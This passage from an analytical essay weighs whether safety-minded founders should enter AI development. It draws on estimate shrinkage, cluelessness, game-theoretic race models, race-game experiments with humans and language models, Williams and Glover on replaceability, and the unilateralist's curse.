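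Suppose similar ventures have no effect on the risk on average, with a spread of 0.1 points, and the founders estimate that theirs would cut it by 0.22 points, with a typical error of 0.3 points. Combining the two gives an adjusted estimate of 0.022 points, a tenth of the original. A safety project with solid evidence that it cuts the risk by 0.05 points would be a better use of the founders' time.

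However, shrinking an estimate towards zero can't turn a good venture into a harmful one. The adjusted estimate can be negative only if similar ventures do harm on average. If they raised the risk by 0.05 points, it would be −0.023. The result then depends mostly on which ventures count as similar. GiveWell admitted that even for a deworming charity, it didn't know whether the right comparison was other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general. An AI company's founders would presumably choose safety research groups, while their critics would choose new competitors in dangerous industries, and neither choice is obviously wrong.

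Karnofsky also used the formula against Pascal's mugging. Suppose ordinary actions have an average value of 0 and a spread of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error as large as the claim. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so promising more lowers the adjusted value of the mugger's offer. This result relies on the bell curve, which treats extreme values as practically impossible. If very large effects are rare but not that rare, a large claim should be discounted much less. The formula is therefore more useful for correcting ordinary overestimates than for settling the argument over fanaticism.

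None of this is a reason to give up on expected value. In a follow-up, GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky objected to treating a well-understood calculation and a poorly understood one as equivalent when they give the same expected value. A defender of expected value can agree with him about the unadjusted estimates, because the adjustment will normally move the poorly understood one further. If the two still match after the adjustment, the defender sees no reason to prefer the one that is easier to understand.

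Choosing between several plans creates a further bias. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high. In their example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a typical error of 1, yet the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

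Suppose the founders compare three plans for a company, none of which would affect the risk, and their estimate of each plan's effect has a typical error of 0.3 points. On average, the plan that looks best will appear to cut the risk by about 0.26 points, purely by chance. That is more than the 0.22 points in the running example.

The problem persists when some options really are better than others. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) considered options whose true values are one typical error apart. The chooser picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, but still overestimates its value by an average of 0.54, not 0.22 as the original paper had reported.

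The remedy is again to shrink the estimates before comparing them. If the plans are of the same kind and their estimates are equally unreliable, the estimates all shrink by the same proportion and the best plan still ranks first. The adjustment therefore matters most when founders compare their favourite plan with something they understand better, such as keeping their present jobs.

### When even the direction of the effect is in doubt

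Shrinking an estimate requires some idea of what similar ventures achieve. Some philosophers doubt that people know even this much about actions whose consequences extend far into the future. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves distinguishes a simple form of the problem from a complex one.

The simple form of cluelessness resembles Pascal's choice between two shops. A driver who has no more reason to expect good than harm from the distant effects of a trip can treat the two possibilities as cancelling out. Greaves considers this form harmless.

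The complex kind arises when there are serious reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. A safety-minded AI company might attract engineers away from careless rivals, or it might recruit talented people who would otherwise have stayed out of AI. Its warnings might persuade politicians to regulate AI, or convince them that it is powerful enough to be worth racing for. These effects don't cancel out just because nobody knows which is larger.

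One way to represent such doubt is to keep the whole set of reasonable estimates and call option x better than option y only if every estimate agrees:

E_P[u(x)] > E_P[u(y)] for every P in C

In the running example, N is positive on some estimates and negative on others, so neither entering nor staying out is better. Under this rule, unlike under maximin expected utility, the founders may do either.

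The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on the subject, argues that doubt this deep affects almost every attempt to benefit the world impartially, partly because there are important consequences that nobody has thought of. The question is still open. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred launched an essay competition on his argument (*Announcing*, 2026), with a prize of up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique.

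People who maximise expected value reply that everyone has to do something. If founders can't tell which option is better, cluelessness gives them no reason to stay out, and even a slight chance that their best guess is informative is a reason to follow it. They also suspect that the argument proves too much. A reader commenting on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* noted that similar doubts apply to choices about one's own interests, but that they still wouldn't walk blindly into the road outside their hotel.

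The hotel is not a very good comparison, because people have seen what happens to pedestrians who ignore traffic but have never seen whether a safety-minded company makes superintelligence go well.

The first reply is stronger, but it overlooks what founders might do if they set the distant consequences aside. DiGiovanni points out that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people who are clueless about the total effects of their actions. Most people also think it is wrong to expose others to serious danger without their consent. Founders who enter AI development usually need the good consequences to outweigh that objection. If nobody can compare the consequences, the objection stands, and the founders have a reason to stay out that doesn't come from any of the rules above.

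*From Cluelessness to Clarity with a Different Question*, a response to DiGiovanni that considers whether to pause AI development, proposes looking for the less bad option instead of the better one. This has the same problem as maximin. Continuing could end in extinction, and opponents of a pause can describe one that ends with a reckless government building superintelligence in secret. To decide which option is less bad, people still need some idea of how likely each outcome is.

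### Caring about the difference one makes

A founder may also hesitate out of a personal fear of spending a career on something that makes no difference or, even worse, does harm. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this feeling can conflict with wanting the world to be better.

They begin with a child drowning in a pond that has room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to help, but Jacinta wants to do good herself and jumps in first. An AI founder who would rather personally build safe superintelligence than see a more capable group do it makes the same mistake. Wanting to make a difference can therefore make people too keen to enter the field as well as too reluctant.

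Jacinta would do better to ask how much her choice improves the outcome, which is what N measures. But Greaves and colleagues show that this question can also mislead people who are averse to risk in the difference they make. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. Without any help, 100 people will survive in the first and none in the second. Plan A saves one extra person in either future. Plan B leaves 2 survivors in the first and 102 in the second.

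| | First future | Second future |
|---|---:|---:|
| No help | 100 | 0 |
| Plan A | 101 | 1 |
| Plan B | 2 | 102 |

Suppose doing nothing gives an even chance of 100 survivors or none. Plan A gives an even chance of 101 survivors or 1, and plan B gives an even chance of 102 or 2. Anyone who cares only about how many people survive should choose B, by the principle of stochastic dominance. But compared with doing nothing, A adds one survivor in either case, while B leads to either 98 fewer survivors or 102 more, so a person who is wary of doing harm will choose A.

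The same caution can lead a whole group to do less good. Imagine that AI could go wrong in 100 equally likely ways, and that 100 researchers each specialise in a different one. Each researcher can either save one life for certain through other work or save 150 lives if their own problem turns out to be the real one. A researcher who hates the idea of a wasted career may well choose the other work. If all of them do, they save 100 lives, when they would have saved 150 by each working on their own problem, whichever one turned out to be real.

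According to Greaves and colleagues, people who simply maximise the expected difference they make avoid these traps. In the running example, they would enter at +0.08 even though the company will most likely never be pivotal.

This convincingly answers the fear of being useless, but it is less convincing about doing harm. The paper claims only that such preferences don't express pure benevolence, not that they are always immoral. Plan B's 98 victims would have a complaint against whoever chose it, even though the choice was better on average. Someone who thinks it is worse to kill than to let die can refuse plan B without caring about their own glory.

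Aversion to making a harmful difference also depends on what counts as doing nothing. For a founder, doing nothing means staying out, and the worst difference entering could make is −0.89 points. For the chief executive of an existing company, it means carrying on. If closing the company would undo its effect, the worst difference closing could make is −1.00, so the same aversion that stops the founder from starting a company also stops the chief executive from closing one. *Better difference-making views* suggests treating every option as a possible default instead of giving inaction a special status. The worst case is then −0.89 for entering and −1.00 for staying out, the same figures as under minimax regret.

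## How rivals respond to a new entrant

The founders of an AI company can't choose how much race pressure it adds (*a* in the earlier formula), because that depends on what other developers do. Rivals may hurry even if the newcomer is careful, much as Google did after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, and governments face a similar choice if they think other countries are taking fewer precautions.

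The important question for a founder is how much one more competitor adds to the pressure developers already face. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, whose results don't all agree.

### A race in which only the winner's precautions matter

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing disaster.

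A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's "enmity" towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities. The most capable team wins, but it can't take every precaution, because the runner-up could then cut its own safety level and overtake. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up would rather lose than take that risk:

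leader's safety level = (leader's capability − runner-up's capability) ÷ e

The result can't exceed 1. If the leader's capability is 1.5, the runner-up's is 0.9 and e is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If a third team then enters with a capability of 1.3, the lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent, even though the newcomer doesn't win and never builds anything dangerous.

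The leader cuts corners here because it expects that the newcomer otherwise would. If it knew that the newcomer had an enmity of 0, it would still have to worry about the team at 0.9, but only that team, and the risk would stay at 40 per cent. A founder who fears only an accident might have an enmity of 0, but one who also fears what the leader would do with a working superintelligence does not. That second fear is a common reason for believing premise 2, that the likely leader would handle the technology worse.

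Teams may know less than this. If each knows only its own capability, the more capable teams take more precautions and the most capable team still wins. If they don't even know their own, they all choose the same safety level and the winner is random. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The table gives the risk of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2, which means capabilities can differ by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

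| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams increase the danger, and the reason is easiest to see when the teams know nothing. A team that lowers its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but its AI is also more likely to fail in cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams, its chance of winning anyway is only 1/n, so each team has less to lose by being reckless when the field is larger. The gain from a better chance of winning and the loss from a higher risk of failure balance at a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n).

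Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which adding teams lowers the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, only weak teams take risks. With more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

All the teams in this model have the same enmity, so it shows the danger of adding another team like the existing ones. A safety-minded founder is proposing to add a somewhat different kind of team.

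### What rivals know about one another

The table suggests that an entrant should keep quiet about its progress, but other models suggest the opposite. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. A state that learns its rivals' capabilities may discover that it is far behind and compete less, or that the race is close and drastically cut its safety work. On balance, the paper finds that races are less risky when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless a small lead makes victory very likely.

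The two results are compatible because *Racing to the Precipice* models a fully decisive race, in which the highest score wins however small the margin. In a less decisive contest, secrecy may do more harm, since a state that overestimates its rival may skimp on safety needlessly. Secrecy about capabilities also makes it harder for rivals to sustain a slower pace together, as Gan notes of Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms.

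### Whether each further firm makes things worse

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Safety work makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, the model assumes that firms value being first enormously and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic. In the model, as more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to do harm.

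This result is about the number of firms. Neither the paper's abstract nor the school's account mentions private firms that differ in how much they care about safety, so the result is weak evidence against entry by an unusually careful firm. The researchers do discuss one careful entrant, a government project designed to put safety first. They find that it can help in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private companies to be more cautious.

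The result also assumes a fixed pool of resources, whereas a real entrant may bring billions in new investment. In the model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they can do more safety work, but with many firms it makes AGI more dangerous.

When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning. If the catastrophe would harm a firm equally whether it races or holds back, the size of that harm doesn't affect its choice, so even the threat of extinction deters no firm.

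The cancellation is exact only if the firm's own entry leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. A selfish founder might ignore an extra 0.3 percentage points of risk because the prize is so large, but a founder who enters to protect humanity can't, because that risk is the harm the company was supposed to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing is not clearly a state's best choice regardless of what its opponent does, because racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

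*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each choose how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if any player loosens them past an unknown limit, a catastrophe kills everyone. Some players want to win more than others, yet they all end up with the same restrictions. Once one player has loosened its restrictions, staying stricter would lower a rival's chance of winning without making anyone safer, so the rival loosens its own to match. How far they all go depends only on the player who wants to win most.

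A careful entrant in this race soon stops being careful, but its presence may still reduce the risk. In one of Polborn's numerical examples, the keenest player's gain from winning is a tenth of its loss from a catastrophe. A single developer would take no risk. The table gives the risk with more developers for two values of the exponent m in the contest function from the earlier section, which sets how much a stronger technology improves the chance of winning.

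| Number of developers | Risk if the power is 3 | Risk if the power is 30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |

The risk falls as more developers enter after the second, because a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins in a crowded field. These are the lowest risks at which the developers could settle. They could also settle into abandoning every restriction, since none would then gain by being careful alone.

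Polborn has therefore helped to write one model in which a fifth firm makes the race more dangerous and another in which it makes the race safer. The difference probably comes from what firms give up for safety. In his own model, a firm that shows restraint gives up only power, while in the joint model, safety uses resources that get scarcer as more firms enter. Nobody knows which model is closer to the AI industry. But both give a founder a reason not to challenge a sole leader, because doing so turns a monopoly into a race.

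Rivals may also respond by waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes deploy too early because they want a first-mover advantage, but sometimes wait too long because they want a rival to discover the dangers first. Firms are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar. An entrant with an unusual technical approach may therefore add less pressure than one that builds a slightly safer version of its rivals' technology.

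Rivals' responses also depend on how far the technology has moved ahead of safety research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible once the leading technology gets ahead of that research. In one outcome, firms that are level with each other both pause if they are only slightly past this point, but race if they are far beyond it, because each further step adds no more danger than the last, while getting back to safety would take an ever longer pause. A newcomer who hopes to persuade rivals to slow down would therefore do better to arrive early.

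### When a laggard holds back and when it gambles

A successful entrant also changes which developers are behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better, where a disaster harms both. In their model, a state that has fallen behind usually waits if it could tolerate losing, or if its technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning. It deploys early if it would hate to lose and its technology is good enough to win with some luck.

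A simplified version of the choice shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a disaster costs the laggard 1, losing costs it e, and waiting means that it loses for certain. If deploying now has a probability δ of causing a disaster and w of winning, the laggard should gamble when:

e > δ ÷ (δ + w)

With a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a 30 per cent chance of winning, it gambles if e is above 0.25. If the chance of disaster is the same but its chance of winning is only 2 per cent, e has to be above 0.83.

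A close race can be safer than an uneven one. When a bitter, capable laggard catches up, it can compete with technology it understands and no longer needs to gamble. But if the laggard had been holding back, catching up gives it a reason to compete, which raises the risk.

A company that plans to overtake the present leader has a problem, because the old leader will still be competing after it falls behind. The old leader has excellent technology, is used to winning, and may now find that cutting corners is its best way to regain the lead.

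### People playing an AI race

All of these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment on how people actually behave. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies.

Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe opponent, compared with 1 for Safe, and 2 against an Unsafe opponent, compared with 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

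The winner could then lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Tied players faced the same danger, but a player who finished behind did not.

Under the higher caps, two players who always chose Unsafe would earn less than two who always chose Safe. The safe pair would earn 59 units each on average, while the unsafe pair would earn 27 each under the 60 per cent cap and 7 under the 90 per cent cap. Under the 10 per cent cap, the unsafe pair would earn slightly more, at 61 each.

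The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent one, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

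That effect was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. It also disappeared in a simpler regression that didn't let the effect of position depend on the players' last moves. The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. In the simpler regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The two effects are hard to separate because players in this game fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than their opponent.

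I would put more weight on the finding that people copied their opponents than on the paper's title. A reckless entrant may make a cautious rival reckless, but people were also more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had played Safe.

The experiment can't show how much pressure a new competitor adds, because every player had exactly one rival throughout. In the game, a setback hurt only the reckless winner, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company responsible. A laboratory may therefore have weaker reasons for caution than these players had. But it also has regulators, staff who can resign and a reputation to protect, none of which existed in a game of about nine rounds between strangers.

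### Language models playing the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested AI models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

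The models also differed in how they responded to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when it was last. When the prompt gave its company's executive a high tolerance for risk, it chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, although Pham and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of adding a player.

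Some of these choices may reflect confusion more than strategy. When the researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Companies run by people with investors, colleagues and years of experience differ greatly from either kind of player, so estimating *a* from the behaviour of either would be unwise.

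### When a safer entrant lowers the risk

A large lead gives a careful company time to take precautions, but the lead has to be very large. In the earlier example from *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader had a capability of 1.5, its nearest rival had 0.9, and the risk was 40 per cent. A newcomer with a capability of 1.7 would lead by only 0.2, and this closer race would raise the risk to 80 per cent. At 2.1, the risk would be back to 40 per cent. The newcomer's entry would therefore make the world safer only if it got further ahead of the old leader than the old leader had been of its nearest rival.

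The same model includes a case that matches Karnofsky's view that the other companies are determined to win whatever happens. When the two leading teams are level, their safety level is already 0, so a newcomer can't lower it and does no harm by entering. But the newcomer also can't win carefully unless it gets well ahead of both. So the more Karnofsky is right about rivals, the more a careful company has to do good in ways that don't depend on winning.

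A company could reduce the risk by publishing a method that makes safety precautions slow development less, even if it never led the race. Rivals would then gain less by dropping those precautions. In the model, halving the slowdown has the same effect as doubling μ, which would cut the risk for three well-informed teams from 53 per cent to 32 per cent.

Safety improvements can backfire, however. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes cases in which making a dangerous technology somewhat safer leads states to deploy it when they would otherwise have held back, which can raise the overall risk of disaster. A safety improvement is more likely to reduce that risk if it is large, or if rivals were going to deploy the technology anyway.

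Rivals might also copy the entrant's caution. In the Chicago model, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, a company that credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety leads its competitors to slow down too. Such a commitment is hard to believe if the company can drop it whenever a competitor gets close. If the danger comes from the least careful developer, as in Polborn's model, persuading four companies out of five may achieve nothing. AI companies have copied one another's written safety policies, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well voluntary measures work in the long term.

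Finally, an entrant can weaken a worse competitor by hiring its staff. In the earlier contest between one careful company and two careless ones, a second careful company with 10 units of new effort raised the chance of a careful winner from 30 to 36.4 per cent. If it took those 10 units from one of the careless companies instead, the chance would be 40 per cent, and the race would not speed up. If the careless company replaced half of what it lost, the chance would be 38.1 per cent.

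But the newcomer is more likely to draw people who care about safety from a company that already employs many of them. If it took its 10 units from the other careful company, the chance of a careful winner would still be 30 per cent, and there would be one more company in the race.

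## What happens when several groups reason the same way

An entrant's rivals may have reasoned the same way, with each group assuming the others will build AI whatever happens. All of them are then relying on replaceability, the claim that if one actor declines to do something, another will do it anyway. Philosophers have mostly argued about this claim in connection with weapons research.

### George and the keener chemist

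The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist replies that the research will continue without George, and that the job would otherwise go to someone with no scruples, who would probably pursue it more zealously.

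According to Williams, a utilitarian has to say that George obviously should take the job. If only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine Williams calls negative responsibility. He thinks this doctrine gives the wrong answer in George's case. It requires George to drop one of his deepest commitments because of another man's enthusiasm, and Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity.

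Williams doesn't think people should always refuse to take part in wrongdoing. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept, though he denies that this is obvious.

An AI founder's stakes are more like Jim's than George's, but the founder knows much less than Jim, who is certain what will happen if he refuses. The villagers in front of Jim are also begging him to accept, while most of the people a founder hopes to save have never heard of the plan, and many don't exist yet.

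The philosopher Jonathan Glover takes the older chemist more seriously. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish version of his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, he notes that the excuse would cover almost any wrong, since somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer. But he also thinks people should judge acts by their total consequences, so anyone who objects to the job has to find consequences the older chemist left out.

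Glover finds several effects that count against George taking the job. George might do useful research elsewhere, whereas the keener man, if he lost this job, would probably pick his next one without much thought for its usefulness. Accepting would make weapons research slightly more respectable among colleagues who value George's opinion, while refusing on principle could make it less respectable. If he took the job intending to work slowly, he would have to deceive his employers for years, and the habit of deceit might spread to the rest of his life. Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a family to support and no other prospects might be right to accept.

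A respected safety researcher who founds an AI company probably influences colleagues more than George would, because the researcher signals to the whole field that building AI is reasonable.

Glover is unimpressed by people who protect their own moral purity when others suffer for it. If Jim couldn't bring himself to shoot, we might admire his horror of killing even though it led him to the wrong decision. Glover thinks we should feel differently if Jim explained that he had read Williams and wanted to preserve his integrity, even if nineteen people he could have saved would die.

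Glover also warns against treating a small harm as no harm. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. They feel guilty, so when they return a week later, each bandit takes only one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, or one whole lunch. Kagan (2011) discusses other cases in which many acts together do harm even though no single act seems to make a difference.

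Race pressure may work the same way. If five companies each add 0.3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, together they add 1.5 points, though nobody could detect any one company's share. But Glover applies this principle only to harms that build up gradually. If one close rival is enough to make the leader race at full speed, the fifth company may add nothing.

### A forecast that comes true because people act on it

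In George's story, the keener chemist's plans don't depend on what George does. But founders of AI companies are more visible than George, and their decisions can change what other people decide.

Suppose ten groups could each start an AI company. The first will enter whatever the others do, the second will enter if one other group has, the third if two others have, and so on. Once the first enters, all ten do. Each of the last nine can truthfully say that another group would have built AI anyway. But if the second group had stayed out, there would have been one developer and no race, and if the fifth had stayed out, there would have been four developers instead of ten. Premise 1 is therefore true for these groups on its weak reading but false on its strong one.

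Glover calls this kind of self-reinforcing change a spiral. For example, when people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer people buy it. He concedes that people usually can't tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go. A founder likewise can't be sure whether their company is the second group to enter or the tenth, or whether all the others would enter anyway, as Karnofsky believes Anthropic's competitors would.

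Expectations can have the same effect before anyone has entered. Suppose five groups would each prefer that nobody built AI, but each would enter if it expected another to. Nobody enters if they all expect the others to hold back, and everybody enters if they all expect the others to. Either forecast turns out to be correct, so if there is a race, the people who predicted it will think events have proved them right.

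A common response to George's case is to ask what would happen if every scientist took such a job. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, replies that the question has to describe George's situation fully, by asking what would happen if scientists took these jobs whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise do so. The answer is then the same as for George alone. This reply takes other people's choices as given. It works for each of the five groups separately, but when they all act on it, they all build something that none of them wanted.

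### The unilateralist's curse

Too many groups may enter even if they have no influence on one another. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when any one of several groups can act alone, the most optimistic one acts, so harmful actions happen too often. Their example is Thomas Austin, who introduced a dozen or two English rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but only one had to think that a few rabbits would do little harm.

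Let V be the true value of an action and n the number of groups that could take it. Each group's estimate is V plus a random error, and the group acts if its estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, then:

chance that a given group acts = 1 − F(−V)

chance that at least one group acts = 1 − F(−V)^n

Suppose that entering AI development is worth −1, and that the groups' errors in estimating this value are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A group enters only if its error is above +1, which makes its estimate positive. The chance of this is about 31 per cent. The chance that five groups all avoid this mistake is 0.69^5, or 16 per cent, so at least one enters 84 per cent of the time. With ten groups, the chance that at least one enters is 97.5 per cent.

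None of these groups is selfish, and their estimates are right on average. But the most optimistic group determines what happens, and the highest of five estimates averages about +1.3. The same thing happens at auctions. As Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, points out, a winning bidder may well have paid too much, because everybody else thought the item was worth less. (In the optimizer's curse, by contrast, a single chooser picks the most overrated of several options.)

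The model simplifies AI by assuming that the action is equally good or bad whoever takes it, whereas founders usually believe that their company would be better than someone else's. They could be right, but their estimates still all depend on some of the same facts, such as how hard it is to make AI safe.

The calculation also assumes that the groups' errors are independent, but people who start AI companies out of concern about safety have often read the same essays and worked with one another. If all five groups made the same error, the chance that anyone enters would fall from 84 to 31 per cent, but whenever one entered, all five would. The average number of entrants is about 1.5 in both cases. If each additional company does more harm than the last, identical reasoning is therefore more dangerous than independent reasoning.

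The curse makes founders' own enthusiasm weaker evidence than it seems, especially if other capable people considered the same plan and rejected it. It does not show that entering is harmful. If V were +1, entering would be right, and somebody would almost certainly do it.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should become reluctant enough to cancel the bias. One way is for the groups to share evidence before deciding. Another is for each group to ask what the action would be worth if every other group had judged it less favourably. A third, summarised in the paper as "comply in action, defy in thought", is for the groups to keep their separate opinions but decide collectively.

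The second method doesn't require the groups to talk to one another. In the paper's example, the true values of possible projects are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so are the errors in the groups' estimates. A group on its own should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two groups should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four should require one above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* therefore argues that whether the curse applies to a group depends on how it reasons. But to use this method, founders would need to know how many others had considered the same plan, which is hard to find out because people who decide not to start a company seldom announce it.

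The table gives the chance that entry goes ahead under each way the five groups might decide, again with errors that have a standard deviation of 2.

| Who decides | Entry is worth −1 | Entry is worth +1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any group can enter alone | 84% | 99.7% |
| One group, picked in advance, decides for all | 31% | 69% |
| The groups take a majority vote | 17% | 83% |
| The groups average their estimates | 13% | 87% |
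| Any group can veto entry | 0.3% | 16% |

Vetoes almost eliminate harmful entry, but they also block good projects 84 per cent of the time. The curse is reversed, because the most pessimistic group now decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this situation to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block most resolutions.

Vetoes can also block caution. If an international pause in AI development would work only if every leading developer joined, the developer least worried about the danger could prevent it. The most optimistic group would then control both the start and the end of a race.

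Voting and averaging do much better in the table, but the result depends on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have developed the ability but chose not to because they thought the project was bad. A vote among today's leading AI companies would have this flaw, since they all chose to enter the field. Deferring to national law has a different problem, because the country most in favour of a project will probably allow it.

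Scientists have sometimes agreed on a procedure. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines for resuming the work. AI companies would find it harder to reach such an agreement, because they have far more money at stake than the microbiologists did.

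A serious objection to conformity is that people who defied their peers have often turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the puzzle about the two urns, also leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues concede it isn't at all clear that following their principle would have improved history. They reply that people may remember the dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

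The historical record is reassuring about actions whose failures society can recover from, because a few great successes can outweigh many failures. A founder who thinks AI might end humanity can't rely on that record.

### How well people judge their own odds

The curse can arise without any bias, but people who start businesses are often biased about their own chances. In a 1988 survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 81 per cent put their own chance of success at 70 per cent or more, while only 39 per cent rated other businesses like theirs that highly. A third were certain they would succeed.

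In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Camerer and Lovallo tested whether this kind of confidence draws too many people into a market. Without consulting one another, players decided whether to enter a market with room for a limited number of firms. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. The ranking was random in some rounds and depended on how well players did on a test in others.

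When the ranking was random, the entrants made a combined profit in 77 per cent of rounds and gained an average of $16.87 per round, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab. When the ranking depended on skill, they made a profit in only 40 per cent of rounds and lost an average of $1.56 per round. Each surplus entrant cost the group $10, so on average nearly two more people entered each round when they were betting on their own ability.

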